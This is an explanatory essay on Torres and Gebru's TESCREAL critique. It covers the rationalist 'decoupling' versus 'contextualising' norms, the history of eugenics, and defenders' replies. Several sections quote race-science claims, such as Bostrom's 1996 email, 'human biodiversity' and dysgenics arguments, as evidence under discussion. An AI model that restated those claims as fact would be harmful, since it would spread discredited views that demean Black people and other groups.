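# Torres and Gebru's TESCREAL critique and the dispute over rationalist "decoupling"

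## The seven movements, the two authors and what "decoupling" means

TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term in 2023 for what they regard as one connected body of thought. They argue that it descends from eugenics, the project of improving the human population by influencing who reproduces, and that it drives companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. They also complain that people in these movements tolerate old claims about race, intelligence and breeding as long as someone presents them in the name of reason and evidence. Many of the people they criticise reply that a claim should be judged on its evidence.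 Observers often call judging claims this way "decoupling".

Gebru founded and directs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* also credits her with a memoir and manifesto, *The View from Somewhere*. Her earlier work dealt with the harms of AI systems already in use. She co-wrote "Datasheets for datasets", which proposes that people who assemble training data should document it, and "Stochastic Parrots", which covers the risks of large language models. A dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" ended her time at Google in December 2020.

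Torres studied philosophy and neuroscience, writes mainly about human extinction, and used to belong to the movements they now criticize. By their own account, they identified as a longtermist until about 2019. In June 2023 they said they had "participated in the TESCREAL movement over the past decade" and now thought it destructive. They know many of the texts and people firsthand, and have old quarrels with some of those people.

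### How the acronym appeared

On 23 January 2023 the news site Truthdig opened *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series curated by Torres. The first essay, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, was about a racist email that Bostrom, later an influential Oxford philosopher, had sent to a mailing list in 1996. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL while the series was under way, according to Truthdig's announcement of a joint appearance, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Gebru used the word often on social media and gave a talk on the joint work at a machine-learning security conference that year, which *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) cites.

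Torres gave the fullest early explanation of the acronym on 15 June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. By then the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had picked up the word, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. In the article, Torres described proposing the acronym because the paper they were writing with Gebru kept having to repeat seven long words. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both authors with the acronym. The journal *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024 as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Until then, people had argued over the label for about a year with only talks, posts and magazine essays to go on. Scholars still use it. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness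 and AI safety, uses the bundle to explain where the AI safety movement came from.

### The seven movements

Torres put the letters in roughly the order in which the movements appeared, starting in the late 1980s.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay on the acronym, describes it as a belief in developing enhancements that might give people indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, or extraordinary mathematical ability. Torres describes it as a plan to re-engineer the species into "a superior new race of 'posthumans'". The two descriptions cover much the same technologies, but they differ in ways that recur in much of the later argument.

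Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, active in the late 1980s and early 1990s and committed to perpetual progress, self-transformation and rational thinking. It has mostly dissolved into its successors. Singularitarianism adds a forecast: at some point, perhaps once AI systems begin improving themselves, technology will develop faster than people can comprehend, and this "Singularity" will transform human life. Modern cosmism looks further out. Its main text is *The Cosmist Manifesto* by Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel expects humans to merge with machines, upload their minds and eventually engineer spacetime itself. (The word "modern" separates it from an older Russian cosmism.)

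Rationalism here means a community and has little to do with Descartes's philosophy. An essay in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, traces the community to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor who also writes about the dangers of AI, spun off the forum LessWrong for practicing "applied rationality". Scott Alexander, another leading writer on LessWrong, went on to run the blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten.

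Effective altruism (EA) applies similar habits to doing good. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and trying to act on the answer. Longtermism grew out of EA. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes this definition of EA alongside MacAskill's definition of longtermism, the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of ...". A stronger version makes it the overriding priority. The argument for the stronger version relies on how many people could exist in the future. Bostrom has estimated that there could be at least 10^58 digital people, and almost any present concern looks small compared with a number that large.

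Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders, because the same people helped to build several of the movements. The June Truthdig essay uses the word "TESCREAList" in two senses. Near the start it means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means anyone with links to more than one of the movements, which brings in Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Someone who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities on EA advice, but has no interest in posthumans, fits only the second sense.

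### Where the word "decoupling" comes from

Bloggers, most of them in or near the rationalist community, took the word "decoupling" from cognitive psychology and gave it its present meaning in 2018, five years before the term TESCREAL became public. The word does not appear in Torres's January 2023 essay on Bostrom or in the June essay that explains the acronym.

Lucy Keer, who writes the blog Drossbucket, later traced decoupling to a 1987 paper by the psychologist Alan Leslie on how small children pretend (*Cognitive decoupling and banana phones*, 2019). A child who plays telephone with a banana holds the belief "this is a banana". On Leslie's model, the child's mind copies that belief, detaches the copy from the world and changes it to "this banana is a telephone". The original belief stays intact, so pretending does not confuse the child about what a banana is.

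Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies why intelligent people reason badly, applied the idea to adults. He argued that to reason hypothetically, people must keep a temporary model of the world separate from their beliefs about the real one. A standard test uses this syllogism: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things. Most university students accept it as valid, but it is invalid because the first premise leaves open that non-living things also need water. Almost nobody accepts another argument with the same form: all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects. The students know that roses are alive, and that knowledge affects their judgement of the logic. Stanovich called the ability to prevent this effect "cognitive decoupling".

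Sarah Constantin, a blogger interested in the psychology of rationality, summarised this research. Keer's *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018) quotes her definition of the term, the ability to "block out context and experiential knowledge and just follow formal rules". Constantin noted that this ability helps people on tests of both intelligence and cognitive bias, and speculated that there might be an "elite" of people who are unusually good at it. Keer took up that phrase on 8 April 2018, and the blogger John Nerst soon brought the idea into a public quarrel.

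The quarrel was between Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, and Ezra Klein, a journalist and co-founder of the news site Vox. In 2017 Harris had interviewed Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book notorious for suggesting that genes may partly explain the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. Vox published a hostile response by academic psychologists, which Harris took as a smear, and he and Klein debated on air in the spring of 2018. It was hard to say what they disagreed about because, as the online magazine Quillette (2018) pointed out, both thought that nobody should silence Murray, neither supported his social policies, and both deferred to experts on the genetic claim.

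Nerst's answer was that Harris and Klein disagreed about what sort of conversation they were having. For Harris, the racial IQ gap was a scientific question, and Murray's treatment showed what happens to people who report unwelcome data. For Klein, it was also a political question, with a long American history that no honest discussion could leave out. Nerst called people like Harris high decouplers and people like Klein low decouplers. A high decoupler thinks that once a speaker has said "by X I don't mean Y", listeners should consider the claim on its own. A low decoupler thinks that whoever puts an idea forward is also responsible for its history and implications, whatever they disclaim. Each then misreads the other. Low decouplers see the attempt to isolate a claim as "a lack of empathy for those threatened", and high decouplers see the refusal to allow it as bias.

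This is a good description of two people talking past each other, but it goes well beyond the psychology it draws on. Stanovich's puzzles have a right answer that background knowledge hides, whereas Harris and Klein disagreed about what the question was. Nothing in the experiments suggests that Harris would do better than Klein at syllogisms. Keer also noticed that Leslie and Stanovich meant one definite belief interfering with another, while Nerst's "context" includes many associations and allusions. She credits the writer David Chapman with observing that if toddlers playing pretend with bananas can already decouple, then decoupling in that basic sense cannot be what separates rational adults from irrational ones.

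### A skill, a disposition and a norm

"Decoupling" now has three meanings, which Tabarrok (2024) lists in *A High Decoupling Failure*: a cognitive skill, a personal disposition and a cultural norm. The skill is what Stanovich measured, and people have more or less of it. The disposition is a readiness to use the skill unprompted and to feel comfortable doing so. The Oxford Uehiro Centre (2022) uses this second meaning on its practical ethics blog when it describes high decouplers as people who, "like many philosophers", are at ease isolating one claim from the claims around it. The norm is a rule about what speakers and listeners owe each other.

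A person can have the skill of decoupling without accepting the norm. A barrister may be superb at separating a legal point from the person who benefits from it and still think it wrong to talk that way at a funeral. The TESCREAL dispute is mostly about the norm, meaning whether a community should let people discuss, say, the heritability of group differences without answering for where such talk has led. Evidence that decoupling correlates with high test scores is relevant to the skill but doesn't show which norm a community should adopt.

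Considering context can also help people find the truth. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post cites the philosopher Neil Levy's work on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence is. For example, the fact that investigators ran a drug trial badly is context that should make a reader trust the result less. Someone who refused on principle to consider anything beyond the trial's own figures would reason worse.

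### Leong's blue-eyed murderers

In a post of 14 May 2018, the LessWrong contributor Chris Leong gave the norms their usual names, decoupling norms and contextualising norms. Leong illustrated them by asking whether a speaker may simply state an invented statistic, that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of everyone else.

Suppose someone says that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the general rate. Under decoupling norms, this is acceptable if it is true and the speaker provides the data when asked. Listeners may dispute the figures, but complaining about the effect on blue-eyed people is considered rude or an attempt to change the subject. Under contextualising norms, the speaker should also have considered that the statement may stigmatise a large group, and a listener who accepts the figures can still fairly object. The speaker should at least add a disclaimer. If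 the general rate is 5 murderers per 100,000 people, the blue-eyed rate is 10, and the disclaimer would point out that the other 99,990 have murdered nobody.

Leong later rewrote *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*. The current version replaces the blue-eyes example with one about birth in an even-numbered year, and it states each side's case more fully. The decoupler now worries that compulsory disclaimers are a soft form of censorship that leads to harder forms. The contextualiser insists that nobody is being asked to say anything false, only to be prudent about a few charged subjects. Leong presents the two norms as ends of a spectrum, thinks either can become dogmatic, and wants to keep at least some places for decoupled talk.

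Effective altruists have linked to the post in discussions of Torres and related subjects. Commenters on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, did so in April 2021 under a response to Torres's "The Case Against Longtermism". Another commenter linked to it in May 2024, in a thread about a *Guardian* article that connected Bostrom's Oxford institute with "eugenics on steroids".

Not every rationalist accepts the division between decoupling and contextualizing. Davis (2019), in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, argues that everyone expects speakers to consider some context, and that the disagreement is over which context is relevant. Davis draws on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that listeners assume a speaker is telling them what they need to know, no more and no less. A host who tells a guest that the washing machine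 is by the stairs, without mentioning that it is broken, misleads the guest with a true statement.

Davis puts Leong's statistic into two conversations. In the first, Della tells her aunt about a third date with a blue-eyed man, and the aunt replies with the murder rate. The aunt is wrong to bring it up, regardless of stigma, because the figure might only move Della's risk from one in a million to one in 500,000, and two dates have already taught her far more about the man than his eye colour can. In the second, somebody asks a film-maker why so many of the murderers in a prison documentary have blue eyes, and the same statistic is the obvious answer. Davis fears that once "contextualising" counts as a respectable norm, people will use it to stifle any discussion they dislike by demanding disclaimers. Davis also admits to having no general account of what makes a fact relevant.

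## Torres and Gebru's case: eugenic descent, race science and the language of reason

Torres and Gebru make three arguments that are easily confused. They trace the TESCREAL movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. They say that leading members still share the old eugenicists' prejudices, or are at least comfortable associating with people who do. And they say that the community's talk of reason and evidence protects those prejudices from the criticism they would get elsewhere. Each argument needs its own evidence, since a movement with disreputable founders can have decent members, or the reverse.

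### From Galton to the posthuman

Torres defines eugenics as any attempt to improve the "human stock", whether through sterilisation laws or gene editing. Francis Galton, Charles Darwin's cousin, popularised the idea in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) and coined the word in 1883. He argued that if people with desirable traits had more children than everyone else, those traits would spread. In *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer published by Truthdig, Torres divides the policies that followed into positive and negative eugenics. Positive eugenics encouraged the "fit" to have large families, and Americans held "better baby" and "fitter family" contests to promote it. Negative eugenics tried to stop the "unfit" from having children. California alone sterilised some 20,000 people against their will, and the Nazis studied its programme before designing their own.

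*A Short History of Eugenics*, which Torres wrote for Truthdig, lists eugenics programmes that continued or began after the war, although many people assume that Nazi crimes ended eugenics. Finland sterilised more than 55,000 people between 1951 and 1970, Sweden stopped only in 1975, and Japan passed a eugenics law in 1948 and kept it until 1996. Eugenics was therefore still government policy in several democracies when the biologist Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

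Huxley connects the eugenics movement to transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism", writing in 1950 that once enough people believed in it, humanity would stand "on the threshold of a new kind of existence". In 1957 he wrote that the species could transcend itself as a whole, and he saw control over heredity as one means of doing so. Both texts predate his presidency but describe the same project. Torres grants that Huxley, after watching Nazism rise, wanted eugenicists to give up racism.

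At a live Truthdig event, Torres divided eugenics into two waves according to method. First-wave eugenicists tried to change who had children, which took generations to produce results. Second-wave eugenics grew out of genetic engineering in the 1970s and talk of nanotechnology in the 1980s, and it requires neither waiting generations nor controlling who has children. Even parents whom Galton would have discouraged from having children could, in principle, have a child with a very high IQ. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics" because parents make the choices without state interference, although Torres thinks that in practice it would restrict freedom too. The older eugenicists wanted to keep the human species from degenerating and to perfect it, whereas transhumanists want to go beyond it.

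The line of descent continues through particular people. According to Globaia, a website that outlines the *First Monday* paper section by section, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2002 he introduced "existential risk", which became the central concept of longtermism. Torres recounts in *Understanding ‘longtermism’* (2022), an essay for Salon, that Bostrom first defined it as anything that would prevent a posthuman civilisation. The same essay calls transhumanism "the child of eugenics". Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, later wrote that keeping humanity as it is might mean giving up most of its potential. Torres sets that remark beside Huxley's hope that the species would fulfil "its real destiny".

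Gebru reached the same conclusion from the history of AI. She had long noticed eugenicist undertones in the field but expected the connection to be roundabout. Then she read the first book on AGI, which Ben Goertzel produced with a collaborator in 2007. She found that he wanted to build "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity, and told the Truthdig audience that "the link is direct".

The overlap of people and aims is well documented, but it doesn't show that today's transhumanists inherited the racism along with the aim. Many of them object to inferring a movement's present character from its origins. Their association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, condemns the coercion of the old programmes and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres replies that every revival of eugenics has promised to be scientific this time and free of the old bigotry. That reply is persuasive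 only if the bigotry is still there, which is why much of the case concerns what particular people have written.

### Bostrom's email and his apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, sent the Extropians' mailing list an email asserting, in a single crude sentence, that black people are less intelligent than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then explained that he was talking about averages. From what he had read, he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he said he might have the facts wrong. He denied disliking black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He predicted that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he wrote out what they would hear, using a racial slur.

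The email was about persuasion, though the claim and the slur drew nearly all the later attention. Bostrom concluded that he and many others on the list would appreciate "unabashed objectivity", while with outsiders it might be "a less effective strategy". In terms bloggers settled on 22 years later, he was describing one audience that decouples and another that contextualises. He treated the difference as a problem of presentation, and in the passage that Truthdig printed he did not consider whether outsiders might have good reason to hear the sentence as they did.

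Another member of the list wrote that he would most like to see the white and black races separated, and some subscribers objected to both men. A year later, a group of Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent new students a pamphlet declaring that women and minority students there were, on average, less intelligent and less ambitious than their classmates.

Torres came across Bostrom's email in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the thread, one of whom confirmed it was genuine. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's long-time collaborator, who seems to have warned Bostrom. In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology to pre-empt the story. He said that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material and that he feared a smear campaign. He called his use of the slur "repulsive" and mentioned donations to the charities GiveDirectly and Black Health Alliance.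 He wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to people who knew more.

Sandberg shared the apology on Twitter, writing that the email did not represent the man he had known for 25 years and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Someone who had been a student in Britain in the mid-1990s replied that it was just as offensive then.

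Torres thinks that to apologize well, a person must show understanding of the harm and real remorse, and take concrete steps to put things right. Torres saw almost no understanding in Bostrom's apology, and more concern for public relations than regret. The donations might count as concrete steps, but Torres gives them no credit. Torres was most troubled that Bostrom had disowned the words without saying that the claim behind them was false, and found it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that he still believed it. Gebru was inclined to rate the apology and Sandberg's thread as worse than the original email, because the two men had written them with the public in mind.

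Torres's conclusion goes beyond what Bostrom wrote in his apology. Someone who leaves a question to the experts may privately think the answer is yes or no, or may have no opinion. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that Bostrom, having once told a mailing list that the claim was true, should have told his readers plainly whether he still thought so.

### IQ, fertility and Charles Murray

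Torres says that people can change, that one statement should not define a life, and that the email was meant only as background to what Bostrom wrote afterwards. Torres's main evidence is Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among them. "Dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic", and the word is common in the older eugenics literature. Bostrom observed that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated "in some places". He suggested that if such selection continued for long enough, people might evolve to be less intelligent and more fertile.

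The passage does not mention race. Torres interprets the words "in some places" as a reference to it, since white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups. A chapter that Bostrom and Sandberg published in 2017 gives firmer support. Torres quotes a sentence in which they repeated the claim that IQ and fertility correlate negatively in many modern societies, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. The sentence does not mention race, but it rests partly on a racial comparison. One of the cited papers reports that black people scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation below white people on vocabulary tests, and argues that earlier researchers had missed the dysgenic trend partly because they left nonwhites out of their samples.

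The bluntest later example is a leaked email in which Scott Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, was "probably partially correct". He begged the recipient never to tell anyone and threatened, perhaps jokingly, to leave the internet forever or take a horrible revenge. The secrecy makes the email more useful to Torres than a public statement would be, because Alexander was doing roughly what Bostrom had recommended in 1996, speaking frankly to insiders while managing what outsiders heard.

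Alexander made a different argument on his blog, that "dysgenics is real". Educated people have fewer children than uneducated people. If educated people also have, on average, genes for higher intelligence, then the genetic part of the population's intelligence must be falling. He thought the fall too slow to be "apocalyptic". The argument concerns education, not race, and depends entirely on the assumption about genes. Torres still objects to it, as the same worry that once motivated sterilisation laws and immigration limits.

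Some of the other evidence is weaker. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures from *The Bell Curve* on how IQ relates to poverty, crime and welfare. Torres complains that they treated Murray as an ordinary authority, not that they endorsed his views on race. When asked in 2012 to design a eugenics programme, Yudkowsky proposed cash bonuses for parents whose children looked likely to benefit society, and advised starting with textbooks on animal breeding. Torres concedes that this was a fictional exercise and cites it to show how relaxed the community is about eugenics. In 2019 Yudkowsky tweeted in alarm about falling IQs in Norway, but added that the fall appeared within families and so could not come from immigration or dysgenic breeding. The tweet shows that he was familiar with the idea of dysgenic decline, but hardly that he believed in it.

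Other evidence concerns the value these writers place on intelligence. In a 2014 paper, Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman estimated that repeated embryo selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points, more than the gap between an average person and anyone alive. A laboratory would pick the most promising of ten embryos, grow ten more from its stem cells, and repeat the cycle ten times. The Salon essay also quotes the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, another early longtermist. Beckstead reasoned that workers in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving a life there is, other things being equal, substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He didn't mention race or IQ, but he ranked lives by what they were likely to contribute, which Torres sees as a surviving eugenic habit.

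Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, tested a way of scoring people by "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. Candidates could earn points for IQ only if theirs was above 120, and someone with an average IQ of 100 would lose points. People who worked on poverty or climate change also scored low, and people who worked on AI scored highest. Cremer also wrote that intelligence "plays a dominant role in EA", and that members admire certain leaders as intimidatingly clever and treat their time as precious.

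PELTIV is the best evidence that a preoccupation with IQ went beyond a few writers and their blogs. It is evidence of hierarchy rather than racism, since Cremer describes no ranking of groups. The metric is still relevant to Torres and Gebru's charge, which covers ableism and classism as well as racism, but it cannot replace the leaked emails as evidence of racism.

### Toleration in the name of reason

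Torres says that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds these views, but argues that nobody can dismiss them as fringe opinions because influential and respected members of these movements have "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them.

The evidence for toleration is mostly an absence of public objections. Sam Harris defended Murray after interviewing him, and Harris has argued elsewhere that it would be a "miracle" if genetically different populations all had the same average IQ. MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord later went on Harris's podcast, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* carries Harris's endorsement. Torres asked MacAskill about the endorsement in a public question session on Reddit, and someone quickly deleted the question. Torres knew of no leading longtermist who had publicly objected to what Harris said. But people go on popular podcasts for many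 reasons, and not everyone in EA stayed quiet about race. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's email within days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish researcher on existential risk, wrote that people who had long thought of Murray as a racist owed Murray the small favour of hearing the Harris episode, where they would discover "what a wise and sane person he really is". Torres sees this as how toleration spreads. A respected host gives Murray's claims a calm hearing, which makes them look scientific, and listeners conclude that the earlier hostility was prejudice.

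Harris had added a disclaimer that there is no argument for discrimination and that people should judge each person on individual merits. Under decoupling norms, this should settle the matter. Torres refuses to apply those norms and replies that the disclaimer "in no way mitigates" the claim.

The historical part of the argument explains the refusal. Seneca, the Roman philosopher who advised Nero, defended drowning weak and abnormal infants as the work of reason rather than anger. Galton drew on his cousin Darwin's theory of evolution, and Hitler's deputy called the Nazi programme "applied biology". Torres concludes that powerful white men have long used words like "science", "evidence" and "rationality" against marginalised people. Effective altruists now use the same words to define their work. Gebru similarly argues that the eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible, and that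 nobody announces a plan to be as evil as possible.

Gebru distrusts the rationalist style of thinking as well as the vocabulary. When she first heard of effective altruism, more than ten years before the Truthdig event, she was bothered by "making things abstract", the attempt to help a distant "global something" without connecting to the people nearby. She said rationalists seem to want to communicate like robots. Torres illustrated this with Yudkowsky's best-known thought experiment, a choice between one person being tortured for fifty years and an unimaginably large number of people each feeling a barely noticeable irritation in the eye. Yudkowsky held that a person who adds up the discomfort properly should choose the torture. On Torres's account, rationalists think emotion distorts clear thinking, so they don't treat a reader's horror at the answer as a reason to reject it. The same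 training would teach someone to set aside their disgust at a claim about race.

Torres and Gebru do not ask anyone to abandon evidence. Torres says there is none for a genetic gap in intelligence between racial groups, and points readers to a large scientific literature against such claims. They therefore need a way to tell an honest appeal to evidence from one used to deflect criticism, since the two sound alike and eugenicists' use of scientific language does not make every use of it suspect. The closest they come is to identify a pattern of behavior. If members of a community repeatedly give Murray a patient hearing but lose patience with the people who complain, who gets heard depends on something other than evidence.

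### From eugenics to AGI

In 2022, before the acronym TESCREAL existed, Gebru posted that longtermism "is eugenics under a different name", as Taipei Times (2023) reported. In their *First Monday* paper, she and Torres used this charge to explain why companies want AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the values behind the AGI project come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, that the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people who pursue it, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. They do not say that everyone in AI holds these ideologies, and Globaia's outline notes that many people in the field are unaware how close they are to them.

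Gebru pointed out that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, and that the AI company Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from backers close to effective altruism, chiefly the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The longtermist calculations that make present concerns look small also make the harms of building AGI look small. Gebru's example was the Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT. One of them said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. In a passage that Daily Maverick (2024) quotes, she and Torres say that AGI research diverts resources toward an ideal that self-appointed "vanguards" of humanity have designed.

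Torres and Gebru base their practical advice on a separate argument about engineering. An engineer can specify what a program for transcribing Swahili speech should do, try it on recordings from different speakers and count the mistakes, but nobody can write such a test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* illustrates the difficulty with the developers' own definitions of AGI, which conflict. Torres and Gebru therefore want researchers to stop pursuing AGI and build systems with a defined task and a safety procedure to match, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises as a call for well-scoped systems.

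A reader can accept that advice and reject everything about Galton and Huxley. Later writers have tended to take up only one of the two. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among the scholars who question the motives and values behind AGI, but its own objection is that the goal has caused lasting controversy in the field because researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. *Whose Safety?* instead discusses race.

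## The rationalist, effective altruist and transhumanist replies

Effective altruists began answering Torres in 2021, two years before the acronym appeared, when Torres was criticizing only longtermism. Those early replies are mostly about ethics and whether Torres quotes people fairly. Once the term TESCREAL had caught on, defenders also asked whether the seven movements belong together. Several replies contain little or nothing about eugenics.

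### Seven movements or one ideology

Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk in 2024, grants that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects an AI that nobody can control to wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths it could have prevented among the sick and the starving. Yet both men assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI is among the technologies that matter most for the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both support voting and the right to criticise rulers. A medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties agree on and need a term like "liberal democracy" for it. Brennan argues that outsiders to Silicon Valley likewise need a term for the beliefs that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

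Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and have no interest in enhancing people or settling space, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist, and Brennan treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023), did not know the meaning of about half the words in the acronym, and thought most other effective altruists didn't either.

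Torres had partly dealt with the missing cosmists in the June 2023 Truthdig essay, which calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and the next three letters variations on it. If so, it hardly matters whether anyone today identifies as a cosmist, but it is also hard to see what the letter adds. Torres answered the broader complaint in a FAQ about the acronym, denying that they had ever claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare, and don't care about AGI or longtermism, would not count. This definition is sensible, but the June essay had also extended the word to anyone with links to more than one movement, so Brennan had some reason to read it broadly.

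James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accuse Torres and Gebru of stringing together links between a network of companies, universities and charities and eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the hostility to Silicon Valley's elites. But they argue that the critique leaves out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies, and that condemning all of them makes it harder for the left to think about new technology. They were still making this case in November 2025 on the politics podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times*, where they also discussed what a futurism that isn't "bourgeois" would look like.

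"Conspiracy theory" seems the wrong name for Torres and Gebru's argument. They rely on published writings, overlapping memberships and known donations, and Torres acknowledges in the June essay that Microsoft and Google are after profit, with the ideology as a further motive. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger objection when they say the critique leaves out the left wing of these movements. People can want posthumans for reasons that Galton would have hated. The socialist novelist Iain M. Banks, for example, imagined in his Culture novels a society that routinely alters its genes and has got rid of racial and gender hierarchy.

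### The argument from descent

Brennan's essay mentions gene selection once and never mentions eugenics. Brennan had written a passage on the eugenics charge, but cut it to help the essay flow and posted it on a blog instead. Other defenders did respond to the argument from descent. They usually object that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, but nobody rejects the structure for that reason.

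In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* (2021), Avital Balwit wrote that doctors have run trials on prisoners of war, but that it would be wrong to conclude that everyone who supports medical trials is morally suspect. Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that transhumanists can likewise condemn what eugenicists did and still look for ways to make people healthier and longer-lived.

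The analogy works against anyone who objects only to the coercion. Medicine could drop the abuse in those trials and keep its purpose, because there was nothing wrong with curing the sick. Torres also objects to the purpose of eugenics, which was to rank people by their traits and produce more of those ranked higher. If that purpose is bad, making the programme voluntary doesn't remove everything wrong with it. Torres also doubts how voluntary it would be, and wrote in the Truthdig primer that the old and new kinds "are really not so different in practice". Critics of liberal eugenics often worry about social pressure. Once most parents select their embryos, other people may blame a couple who decline if their child is disabled. Whether that pressure would amount to coercion depends partly on societies that don't exist yet.

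*Against TESCREALISM* disputes the claim that effective altruism descends from eugenics. It says that effective altruism goes back to MacAskill and Ord, who were not eugenicists, and that an argument of this kind "proves too much" because it could discredit anything. Torres's own primer partly supports the first point. It traces the altruism in effective altruism to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer reasoned that anyone who would wade into a pond and ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give money to save children far away. Nothing in that argument comes from Galton. The link to eugenics came only later and indirectly, through people who cared about both charity and the posthuman future.

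Another defender applied the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing the ancestry of their arguments. According to *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, almost everything Torres and Gebru say about the bundle echoes theological and political arguments from the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and Christians who expected to build a golden age on earth. This doesn't refute Torres and Gebru, but if it is right, they have the same reason as everyone else to want people to judge ideas by something besides ancestry.

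A few people accept the label. The psychologist Diana Fleischman responded to the accusations against Bostrom and effective altruism in *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, arguing that her readers probably agree with eugenics already. She begins with Susan and Patrick, a German brother and sister whom the state never allowed to marry. Patrick spent years in prison for their relationship. Many people support laws against incest partly because the children may inherit serious diseases, and Fleischman counts that as a eugenic reason.

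Her argument shows how much depends on the definition of eugenics. Under a definition as broad as Torres's, Fleischman can include policies that hardly anyone finds monstrous, which makes the label a weaker criticism. But her opening example, in which the German state imprisoned a man, is also awkward for defenders who say that the new eugenics differs from the old because it leaves people free to choose.

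Scott Alexander offered a different kind of defence in his 2017 post "Yes, We Have Noticed the Skulls". He wrote that rationalists knew the obvious objections to a movement like theirs and had condemned those errors from the start. Some longtermists have since given the same answer about racism and eugenics. It is a fair answer to a critic who assumes they have never read any history, but someone can know what eugenicists did and still think the eugenicists had some of the facts right, as Alexander's leaked email about "human biodiversity" illustrates.

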